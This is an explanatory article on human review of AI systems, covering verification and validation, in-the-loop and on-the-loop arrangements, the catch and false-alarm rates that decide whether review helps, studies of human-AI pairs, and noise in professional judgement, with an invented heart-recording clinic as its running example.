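# Human review as a check on AI models: verification, validation and the limits of human judgement

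## What it means for a person to check an AI model

In human review of artificial intelligence, people examine an AI model or its output and accept, correct or stop it. Hospitals, lenders, welfare offices and online platforms rely on it, and European Union law requires it for AI systems in high-risk uses. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system, and intervene when necessary, to sufficiently reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a person who reads every output but never improves anything provides little oversight.

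In the invented example used throughout, a clinic records the electrical activity of a patient's heart, and an AI model labels each recording normal or abnormal. A cardiologist looks at both the label and the recording.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a model or an output meets its specification. Suppose the clinic's contract with the supplier requires the model to match the labels of a panel of cardiologists on at least 95% of the recordings in a fixed test set, and to label each recording within two seconds. Anyone with the test set and a clock can verify this without knowing anything about the clinic.

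Validation means checking that the model serves its intended use under real conditions. The clinic wants to know which walk-in patients should see a cardiologist the same day. A model that meets every term of the contract can still be useless for this, because the clinic's patients may be older than the people in the test set, its recorder may be cheaper, and its nurses may sometimes swap two electrodes when hurried.

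The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes both definitions from ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management vocabulary. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) treats verification and validation as evaluations with different goals, and testing as one of several methods. NIST adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use, the context and the organisation. Developers know their model in depth but seldom know how resellers and customers will use it, while customers know the setting but lack the technical insight. The supplier can therefore verify the heart model on its own but needs somebody from the clinic to validate it.

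Neither check gives certainty. NIST notes that it is generally not possible to prove formally that a large model meets its specification, so evaluators test the model on samples and report likelihoods. Their results can also become outdated. If the clinic buys a new recorder or begins to see younger patients, last year's validation no longer covers what the model is doing.

AI developers often use "validation" to mean curating data or tuning a model. In its draft guidance on AI in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration uses the word to mean confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. A supplier's "validated model" may therefore never have been tried in a clinic. The definitions are still unsettled. In August 2026, NIST was again asking the public how to define testing, evaluation,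 verification and validation, alongside its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

### The model, the output and the action

People check three different objects: the model as a whole, a single output, and an action that an AI agent proposes.

A person checking the model as a whole compares its labels with the cardiologists' labels over many cases, to see how often they match and for which patients the model's labels are wrong. The clinic may then release, restrict, retrain or withdraw the model. A person checking a single output looks at one patient's trace and its label, and the decision that follows is about that patient. Gaube and colleagues call these two kinds of checking systemic and real-time oversight, respectively, and add a compliance layer in which an officer enforces regulations and contracts.

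Checking individual outputs and checking a model's overall performance reveal different faults. A cardiologist who reads one trace at a time could correct every error she sees and never learn that the model misses abnormal rhythms more often in women than in men, because that pattern appears only when someone adds up the cases. A model with a good monthly average can still give a patient the wrong label. One person may do both kinds of checking, overriding individual labels and reporting patterns to the engineers.

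An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a database or a calendar. If the clinic connected the heart model to an agent, the agent might respond to a label by proposing to book a scan, write to the patient or change a prescription. The reviewer would then have to judge whether the label is right, whether the proposed step is appropriate and whether anyone can undo it. Designers usually handle this with a gate, where the process waits for approval. *Usable Is Not Enough* presents a system in which AI agents work through the stages of a systematic literature review (a survey of all the research on a question) and researchers must approve the work at fixed checkpoints. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) covers a similar gate in an AI pipeline for social science. When the lead researcher refused to approve a study because of a design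 flaw, the evaluators counted this as a success for the check, whose purpose is to stop flawed work, and not as a failure of the pipeline. Gaube and colleagues concede, though, that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact.

Checks of one kind or another belong in every phase from design to operation, according to NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*. Applied to the clinic, with a last row for retirement, which NIST's list does not include, the sequence looks like this:

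| Stage | Object of the check | What someone at the clinic or the supplier asks |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Assumptions about data and setting | Do the training recordings come from patients like ours? |
| Development | The model as a whole | Do its labels match the cardiologists' on recordings it has never processed? |
| Deployment | The model within the clinic's routine | Does it work with our recorder, our software and our nurses? |
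| Operation | Single outputs, agents' actions, and the model over time | Is this label right? Is this booking sensible? Are errors becoming more frequent? |
| Retirement | The model as a whole | Do the corrections still leave a reason to keep it? |

Guidance on deployment offers a precedent for the question in the last row. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, holds that a system in need of frequent human intervention has a deficient design and should stay out of production until someone has dealt with the risks. The same reasoning applies to a model already in service that has come to need frequent intervention.

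NIST's *Audience* (2023) recommends, as best practice, separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. A clinic can do this for the model as a whole but rarely for single outputs, because the cardiologist who reviews the label is also the person who uses it.

### In the loop, on the loop

A human in the loop must act before an AI output takes effect, while a human on the loop supervises as the AI acts and may intervene. The cardiologist who signs each label before it enters the patient's file is in the loop. If the labels go straight into the file and she watches a screen from which she can recall any of them, she is on the loop. If she does nothing, the labels take effect only in the second case.

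An on-the-loop arrangement therefore depends on the person noticing in time. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the driver was looking down, and the first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. Human review can come even later on online platforms, where the initial decision to remove a post may be automatic and a member of staff reviews it only afterwards (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

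Timing leaves open how much the person can change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, answer that with the oracle machine, a device from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a step-by-step procedure can compute. An oracle machine is a procedure T with gaps in it. At each gap it puts out a question w, takes in an answer f(w) from outside, and continues from there. The complete computation, written T^f, depends on whoever supplies f, and in human review that is the reviewer. Chiodo and colleagues call a question real if different answers can lead to different final outputs. The power to halt the machine does not count, because halting produces no output. Three arrangements follow:

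- Trivial monitoring contains no real question. The machine alone fixes the result, and the person can only let it through or stop it. A nurse may release the heart label or discard it.
- Endpoint action contains exactly one real question, and the answer to it is the output. The cardiologist sees the trace with a probability for each class, and chooses the label.
- Involved interaction contains more than one, with potentially no limit fixed in advance. The cardiologist asks for a new analysis without the noisy electrode, enters the patient's medication, compares the result with last year's trace, and goes on until she is satisfied.

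Mathematically, endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, which calls the oracle once, at the end. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, which can call the oracle as many times as the computation needs.

A human in the loop can still be a trivial monitor, although Chiodo and colleagues match trivial monitoring with the human on the loop. A nurse who must click "release" before a label takes effect is in the loop, but she is a trivial monitor if her only alternative is to discard the label. If she can also change the label, the same click becomes an endpoint action. How she uses that option also matters. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a lender's heavy reliance on the agency's score amounted to a solely automated decision. The person at the end of the process looked only at the score, which a machine could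 have done.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, since a person who enters the computation repeatedly has more chances to spot a fault and steer away from it. They acknowledge that after a long exchange nobody may be able to trace which contribution caused an error, and so who should answer for it. Their case rests on the structure of the computation, not on measurements of reviewers, and people have limits that oracles do not. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions in a row are computationally equivalent to a single choice among 2^20 options, a little over a million, but no cardiologist could work through that many.

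### Counting what a reviewer catches

Scoring a model or its reviewer requires a reference answer for each case, the answer that counts as correct. For the heart recordings, it might be the majority label of three cardiologists who worked without the model.

Suppose the model labels 100 recordings, and comparison with the reference answers shows 10 wrong labels. The base rate of error is then 10 in 100, or 10%. The reviewer, who does not know which ten they are, goes through all 100:

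| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overturns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Label correct | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns, here 3 of 90, or about 3.3%. The review starts with ten wrongly labelled recordings and ends with seven, the four she missed and the three she wrongly changed.

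Describing a reviewer's performance requires both the share of errors she catches and the share of correct labels she wrongly overturns. If 10 of 100 labels are wrong, a reviewer who accepts them all makes the right decision 90 times but catches no errors, while one who overturns them all catches every error but also overturns the 90 correct labels. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the psychological theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. In their account, the reviewer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to intervene. If she settles for weaker evidence, she will usually catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

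The reviewer's errors are easy to confuse with the model's. The ten wrong labels might consist of six healthy hearts marked abnormal and four diseased hearts marked normal. The six healthy hearts are the model's false positives, while the reviewer's false alarms are the three correct labels she overturned. The catch rate counts all ten wrong labels equally, although missing heart disease may do far more harm than a needless appointment, so a clinic would benefit from counting missed disease and false positives separately.

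Faults in the reference answers affect all of these numbers. Boman (2023), in *Human-Curated Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Health Data*, describes a pilot study of a model that outlined the adrenal glands in CT scans. The researchers scored how well its outlines overlapped with radiologists' outlines, with 1.00 being a perfect match. The median score was 0.89, but several scans scored zero. When another radiologist inspected those scans, the main cause was found to be a labelling bug in the radiologists' software, which had swapped the left and right glands. On some scans the model had done better than the reference. The score measured how closely the model matched the human answers rather than how well it found the glands.

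### What every check assumes

Anyone who relies on human review to check an AI model assumes that the reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones and is free to act on that judgement.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks how often doctors will recognise an AI tool's mistakes if the tool diagnoses correctly in 90% of cases and the doctors in 80%. If a doctor reviews the 100 heart recordings and her mistakes are independent of the model's, she will read correctly 8 of the 10 recordings that the model got wrong and misread 18 of the 90 that it got right. She will therefore disagree with the model 26 times and be right in 8 of those cases. This makes her own reading a poor guide to when she should overrule the model's label. She also needs other evidence, such as a fact about the patient that the model had no access to, or a known type of recording on which it fails.

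Working conditions can keep people from using their formal authority to check a system. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS names four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish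 advisers lacked most of the first three, and Robodebt's targets worked against the fourth.

Even a reviewer with all four can go wrong, and the two most important threats are noise and automation bias. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. For example, a cardiologist might pass a trace that a colleague would send back, or that she would send back herself a week later. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough regard to contrary evidence. A cardiologist who sees the word "normal" on the screen is more likely to overlook an irregular beat.

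## When a human check lowers the error rate and when it raises it

### Choosing the goal

A reviewer who is prone to noise and automation bias may still be worth having, depending on what the clinic wants from her. Legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish several roles for the person, among them correcting errors, making the system resilient, justifying decisions, protecting dignity and providing accountability. Someone setting up a review usually has one of four goals in mind:

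- The person and the AI together should make fewer errors than the AI alone. If they also beat the person alone, the pair has synergy: it does better than the better of the two.
- The pair should do no worse than the person would unaided. Researchers call an improvement on the unaided person augmentation.
- The reviewer should catch rare breakdowns, such as a week in which a faulty recorder feeds the heart model distorted traces.
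- Somebody should be answerable for each decision.

These goals can conflict. Suppose the cardiologist misreads 10% of recordings on her own, the model mislabels 2%, and the two together get 5.7% wrong. The review meets the second goal, because the combined error rate is more than two fifths lower than the cardiologist's, but it fails the first, because that rate is almost three times the model's.

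A weak model can defeat the second goal too. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their diagnostic accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI than when they worked unaided.

A reviewer watching for breakdowns has to overrule the model on fairly thin evidence, so she will overturn more correct labels when the model is working normally. Accountability is a further aim, with different requirements. If she hurriedly signs off every label, the clinic has a name on file but the error rate stays the same. Chiodo and colleagues point out that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and they want the law to avoid "scapegoating" that person. A reviewer can fairly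 be held accountable for a decision only if she can change it, which also allows her to introduce errors.

According to *Humanwashing* (2026), the internet is full of claims that having a human "in the loop" automatically provides oversight and better performance, but the phrase is usually defined too vaguely to mean much. Stating the goal makes the claim testable, because each goal calls for a different comparison. The clinic needs the error rate of the model alone to test whether the cardiologist's review reduces the model's errors, and that of the cardiologist alone to test whether the model reduces the cardiologist's.

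### The break-even point

Take the first goal, and let e be the AI's error rate, s the reviewer's catch rate and f her false alarm rate. A share e of the outputs is wrong. She misses 1 − s of those, which leaves e(1 − s) still wrong. The remaining share, 1 − e, was correct, and she overturns a fraction f of it, which adds (1 − e)f new errors. In total:

**error rate after review = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f**

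The formula assumes that the reviewer correctly fixes every error she catches, and that every correct output she overturns becomes wrong. Both assumptions hold when the only possible labels are normal and abnormal, because changing a label always switches it between right and wrong. They may not hold for a written report or a choice among twenty diagnoses.

Review lowers the error rate when the errors it removes outnumber those it adds, that is, when es > (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives the break-even point:

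**e = f / (s + f)**

Above this error rate the check helps, and below it the check does harm. For a reviewer with s = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the break-even point is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. Here is what she does to 1,000 recordings:

| AI's error rate | Wrong labels before review | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Wrong labels after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
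| 7.7% | 77 | 31 | 46 | 77 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 57 |

Review lowers an error rate of 10% to 8.5%, but the same reviewer, working just as well, raises an error rate of 2% to 5.7%. Her review becomes harmful when the model improves because she has few errors left to catch and more correct labels that she might wrongly change.

The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the false alarm rate f to the catch rate s, so halving f shifts it as far as doubling s. A reviewer who overturns labels at random has equal rates, and helps only if the model is wrong more than half the time.

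*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same balance for chains of language models in which one call revises the output of another. If the first output is right 75% of the time, revision helps only if the correction rate is more than three times the corruption rate. At 95%, it must be more than nineteen times. In one experiment on 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 re-solved each problem after receiving a worked solution from another model, Mistral. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but corrupted 114 of its 419 correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and corrupted 10 of its 173 correct ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The starting accuracy and both rates differed between the two runs, so the net change in accuracy is not enough to explain either result.

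People do this as well. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which participants who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy reached only 76% themselves. By the formula, an increase in the error rate from 10% to 24% means they overturned at least 16% of the model's correct predictions if they caught none of its errors, and about 27% if they caught them all. People are notoriously bad at spotting lies, so this is a hard test for a human check, but a clinic may well ask its staff to review a task at which they are just as weak.

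Before-and-after totals cannot determine the two rates any more precisely than this. Estimating them requires cases with known answers, and published rates may use different definitions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for instance, uses "false alarm rate" for the share of incorrect AI advice that people accept, counting only cases where they at first disagreed with it. That is closer to a miss than to a false alarm as defined here.

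### When a flag does not lead to a correction

When outputs are more complicated than a two-way label, finding an error and fixing it are separate steps. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) studied a program that checks language models' chemical claims against databases and makes the model rewrite whatever fails. They express the catch rate as the chance of detecting an error times the chance of repairing it, and the false alarm rate as the chance of flagging a correct claim times the chance that the rewrite makes it wrong.

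Repair succeeded for 80% to 97% of the flagged errors, whereas detection ranged from 19% to 94% depending on the type of claim. The models initially got 22% of molecular formulas wrong. With detection at 82% and repair at 97%, the error-rate formula gives 4.5% after correction, and Polat and colleagues observed 4%.

Repair worked so well because the program supplied the right value from the database. For formation energies, a measure of a compound's stability, the researchers added a second detector to flag answers that changed when the model was asked the same question several times. Detection rose from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate did not fall. The detector could not supply the correct value, only 46% of the rewritten answers were correct, and for one model it also flagged 94% of the correct answers. A reviewer who suspects an error but does not know the right answer is in much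 the same position.

False alarms can also do less damage than the simple formula implies, which makes the reviewer look more accurate than they are. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compares language models reviewing their own answers with models reviewing those of another model family. Self-review detected the most errors but produced no significant gain in accuracy, because it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. It did little visible harm only because the model that wrote the answer gave the same correct answer again in 15 of 18 false rejections. If the model had complied with every rejection, its accuracy would have fallen below the level without review. A nurse who always does what the cardiologist tells her would comply every time, so the cardiologist's false alarms would do their full damage.

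### What a more cautious reviewer could achieve

The break-even formula treats s and f as fixed, but both shift with the reviewer's threshold for intervening. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which also treats checking as signal detection, separates her ability to tell right from wrong from her readiness to act. Sensitivity, written d′, measures the ability:

**d′ = Φ⁻¹(s) − Φ⁻¹(f)**

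Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The reviewer with s = 0.6 and f = 0.05 has a d′ of about 1.9. If her sensitivity stays at 1.9 and all errors are equally serious, the best threshold depends on how often the model is right. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, there are nine correct labels for each wrong one, so she should intervene only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to come from a wrong label as from a correct one. She would then catch 42% of the errors instead of 60% and overturn 1.8% of the correct labels instead of 5%, and the error rate after review would be 7.4% instead of 8.5%.

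When the model is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer should overturn a label only if the evidence is at least 49 times likelier when the label is wrong than when it is right. She would then catch only 14% of the errors and leave nearly every correct label alone, and the error rate would fall from 2% to 1.9%. This restraint keeps her from raising the error rate, but she can barely lower it unless she gets better at telling right labels from wrong ones, which usually means giving her information that the model lacks. If her manager counts only the errors she catches, she has a reason to overturn too many labels, which is especially harmful when the model is accurate.

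### Weighing the errors by their cost

So far every wrong label has counted equally. To weight errors by harm, let m be the harm done by an error that the reviewer removes and n the harm done by one that she adds. Review then reduces total harm when esm > (1 − e)fn, and the break-even value of e becomes fn / (sm + fn).

Suppose that a needless appointment does one unit of harm and a missed case of heart disease does ten. The accurate model gives 20 wrong labels in 1,000. If all 20 are diseased hearts marked "normal", they do 200 units of harm. The reviewer fixes 12 of them but changes 49 correct "normal" labels to "abnormal". The remaining 8 missed cases do 80 units of harm and the 49 needless appointments do 49, for a total of 129. Review nearly triples the number of errors but reduces the harm by more than a third. With this weighting, the break-even error rate drops from 7.7% to 0.8%.

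Review can also reduce the number of errors but raise their total cost. Suppose the weaker model's 100 errors are all healthy hearts marked abnormal, at a total cost of 100 units. The reviewer fixes 60 but wrongly clears 45 patients who do have heart disease. The number of errors falls from 100 to 85, but the cost rises to 490 units. Review would not lower the cost until the model was wrong about 45% of the time. Real errors will be a mixture of both kinds, so the clinic needs to count each kind separately to work out the total cost.

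The decision to review should also account for the reviewer's time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for fields that software has read from financial documents. If a review costs c, an error costs L, and a reviewed field still has a chance r of being wrong, then review is worth its cost when the chance that the field was correct is below 1 − r − c/L. This means that review must lower the error rate by more than c/L. In the worked example, review lowers the rate from 10% to 8.5%, or by 1.5 percentage points, so an error must cost at least 67 times as much as a review. Because some errors cost more and some fields take longer to check, no single threshold can suit all fields.

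A reviewer may decide whether to check by weighing the time it takes against the harm of a missed error. In an experiment from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. Its instructions counted each line it looked up as 3 minutes and each error it missed as 10 hours. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contained an error. The researchers told the reviewer the error rate, and it mostly checked either everything or nothing, switching near the break-even point. Its catch rate therefore depended on how often it expected errors. If human reviewers behave similarly, a catch rate measured on a batch full of errors will be higher than the rate in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

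### What experiments with pairs have found

A clinic can use the formula to decide what to measure, and experiments show how well pairs of people and AI models have performed. The largest collection of results is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that combines studies of people working with generative AI. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

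Effect sizes here are values of Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If cardiologists' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 corresponds to a difference of 5 points. Dividing by the standard deviation allows researchers to pool results for accuracy, speed and quality, but the same g does not make a gain in speed as valuable as a gain in accuracy.

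On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), which is called augmentation. Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a score for the AI alone. In those, pairs did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18), so there was no synergy. A supplier who shows that doctors improve with its tool has shown augmentation, but not that doctors with the tool do better than the tool alone.

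An earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found similar results in 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Humans and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this loss disappears when only studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. But the loss reappears in the newer set of studies, which is almost entirely separate, so it is harder to dismiss as a quirk of early systems.

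In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in pictures. The AI was 73% accurate on both. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds, and with the AI they scored 69% and 90%. Adding a person therefore raised the AI's 27% error rate to 31% on the reviews and lowered it to 10% on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

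Effect sizes vary widely around these averages. The I² statistic estimates the share of this variation that is not due to sampling chance. In *AutoAnalysis*, I² is 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy, so nearly all the variation reflects real differences between tasks, people, systems and procedures. The average of −0.35 is therefore a poor forecast of the effect in any particular clinic.

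Vaccaro and colleagues compared subgroups of experiments to find out what drives the variation. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which can also serve as a design for cross-checks. AI explanations were associated with greater augmentation, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. These comparisons are exploratory. The features overlap across experiments and were not randomly assigned across the studies, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

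AI agents did most of the work in *AutoAnalysis*. They screened 15,495 records, passed 2,403 on to full-text review, included 420 and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues then checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check and not a formal reliability study. An auditing agent from a different model family agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers it checked. However, two models can make the same mistakes, and a sample that small could easily miss an error that affects a few papers in a hundred. The main result holds without the 8 outliers among the 54 experiments, though the shortfall against the better of person or AI alone shrinks to −0.20. The gain over people alone is more doubtful, because smaller experiments reported larger gains.

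### The case for removing the person

In an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who is there to correct its errors would probably make its performance worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they rely partly on the 2024 meta-analysis and expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030. Co-author Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and the health company Curai, and another co-author, Neal Khosla, runs Curai.

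They are right that a model far below the break-even error rate loses accuracy when a reviewer second-guesses all of its outputs. But their argument holds only if the AI is better than the doctors at the clinic's own task, with the clinic's own patients, and most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases. The physician Robert Wachter grants that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts, but he doubts that patients know which facts matter. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, by Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler (in Wachter, 2026), answers with a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI interviewed the patients itself and recommended treatments. Physicians who had access to its recommendations still made worse ones. This is better evidence than a written vignette, though the physicians may not have read the recommendations.

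An analysis of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that AI helps clinicians but that the two rarely achieve full synergy together. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and clinicians who saw the case and the AI output together gained more than those who judged the case first. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that clinicians working with AI did not always outperform the AI alone, and they called the evidence highly uncertain and dependent on context.

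The experiments may also underestimate how well people can work with AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, though the data are compatible with no difference. Among studies in which the AI explained its answers, the difference was larger, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. Still, a cardiologist who learns every month which of her overrides were right is in a different position from someone using an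 AI for the first time in a half-hour session.

Accuracy does not settle who should answer for a decision either. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios, "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). A patient may want a doctor to explain a diagnosis and take responsibility for it even if the doctor adds nothing to its accuracy. That is a reason to make a doctor responsible, but she would not have to check every label. She could answer for the decision to use the model and for how the clinic monitors it.

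Rare breakdowns are the strongest reason to keep a human reviewer, and an experiment with 30 cases is unlikely to include a breakdown. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves argued in 2024 that people may be worth including, even alongside a more accurate AI, if they reduce rare but very serious errors. For example, the heart model might be wrong 2% of the time on a normal day and 30% of the time when the recorder is faulty. With s = 0.6 and f = 0.05, reviewing every label cuts the error rate from 30% to 15.5% on a day when the recorder is faulty, but raises it from 2% to 5.7% on a normal day. If all errors are equally serious, reviewing every label is worthwhile only when the recorder is faulty on more than one day in five. The clinic would do better to have the cardiologist inspect a sample each day and take over the labelling when the sample reveals a fault.

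## Why reviewers disagree and how to measure it

The reviewer in the calculations above has one catch rate and one false alarm rate. A clinic with five cardiologists has five pairs of rates, and each pair may change between a quiet Monday morning and the end of a Friday shift. Whether a wrong label reaches a patient depends partly on who reads the recording and when. The best-known account of this variation is *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein.

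### Bias and noise

Bias is the average error of a group of judgements, and noise is their scatter around that average. Suppose the heart model also measures how long the heart's pumping chambers take to contract and recover in each beat, and the cardiologists correct the figure when they think it is wrong. For one patient the true value is 400 milliseconds, and four cardiologists enter 402, 406, 414 and 418. Their average is 410, so the bias is 10. The entries lie 8, 4, 4 and 8 milliseconds from that average, and this scatter is the noise. The two combine as follows:

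**mean squared error = bias² + noise²**

The four errors are 2, 6, 14 and 18, and their squares average 140. Bias contributes 100 of this (10²) and noise contributes 40, the average squared distance of the readings from 410. The cardiologists would therefore be more accurate if they agreed more closely with one another, even if they still read 10 milliseconds too high on average. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman tells Nesterak he suspects that noise is a considerably worse source of error than bias in many situations.

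This equation requires a true value. A mark for the tone of a letter has no true value, but we can still measure how much several people's marks for the same letter vary.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Suppose an AI system drafts letters to patients, and two doctors, Anna and Ben, mark each draft out of ten.

| Draft letter | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | 8 | 4 |
| 2. Clear and complete | 7 | 7 |
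| 3. Very technical | 8 | 2 |
| 4. Plain, but without a follow-up date | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 7 | 5 |

Anna gives higher marks on average. Level noise is this variation in people's averages. Each doctor's average is one point from their joint average of 6, so level noise² is 1.

If generosity were the only difference, Ben would give every letter two points less than Anna. Instead he gives letter 3 six points less and letter 4 two points more, because he dislikes jargon and she dislikes omissions. Pattern noise is this difference in how people react to particular cases. After allowing for each letter's average and each doctor's generosity, the marks are still off by 1, 1, 2 and 2 points, and the squares of these average 2.5. The total for the two doctors is the system noise:

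**system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²**

The total here is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. A manager who persuaded Ben to be more generous could remove only the level noise, which is less than a third of the total.

Pattern noise has a stable part and a part that changes from one occasion to the next. Ben's dislike of jargon is stable and will still affect his marks next month. But he may also give letter 3 a 2 today and a 4 next month because he is less tired then. This variation within one person is occasion noise, which *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) attributes to passing influences such as fatigue and time pressure. A single round of marking cannot separate the two parts.

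### How much professionals disagree

*Noise*, a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes tests at two financial firms. About 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other put a dollar value on the same few case files. For each pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between the two valuations by their average, so that valuations of $600 and $1,000 differ by 50%. The average difference was 48% at one firm and 60% at the other, while executives had expected 5% to 10%. Among employees with at least five years in the job, the averages were 46% and 62%.

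The later book reports a similar test at an insurance company. According to *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between adjusters settling the same claim. When 828 executives in various industries were asked how much variation they would expect, the median answer was 10%.

The classic study of criminal sentencing measured level and pattern noise separately. In 1979 interviewers gave US federal judges 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud and asked them to pass sentence. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the answers of 208 judges. According to Sibony and Sunstein, the average prison term was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. All the judges agreed on a prison term in only three of the cases, according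 to a University of Chicago podcast.

Differences between the cases explained 45% of the variation in prison terms. Differences in the judges' general severity (level noise) explained 21%. Another 22.8% came from judges reacting differently to particular features of a case (pattern noise), above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the study could not measure occasion noise.

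Judges may give little thought to an invented case with only seven facts. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology describes a study by Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett that avoids this problem by using a Polish judicial examination. Several hundred examinees spent six hours on the same detailed case file, and their careers depended on the result. For the same offender, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% an immediate prison term and 5% a fine. Noise evidently persists even when people study a full case file carefully.

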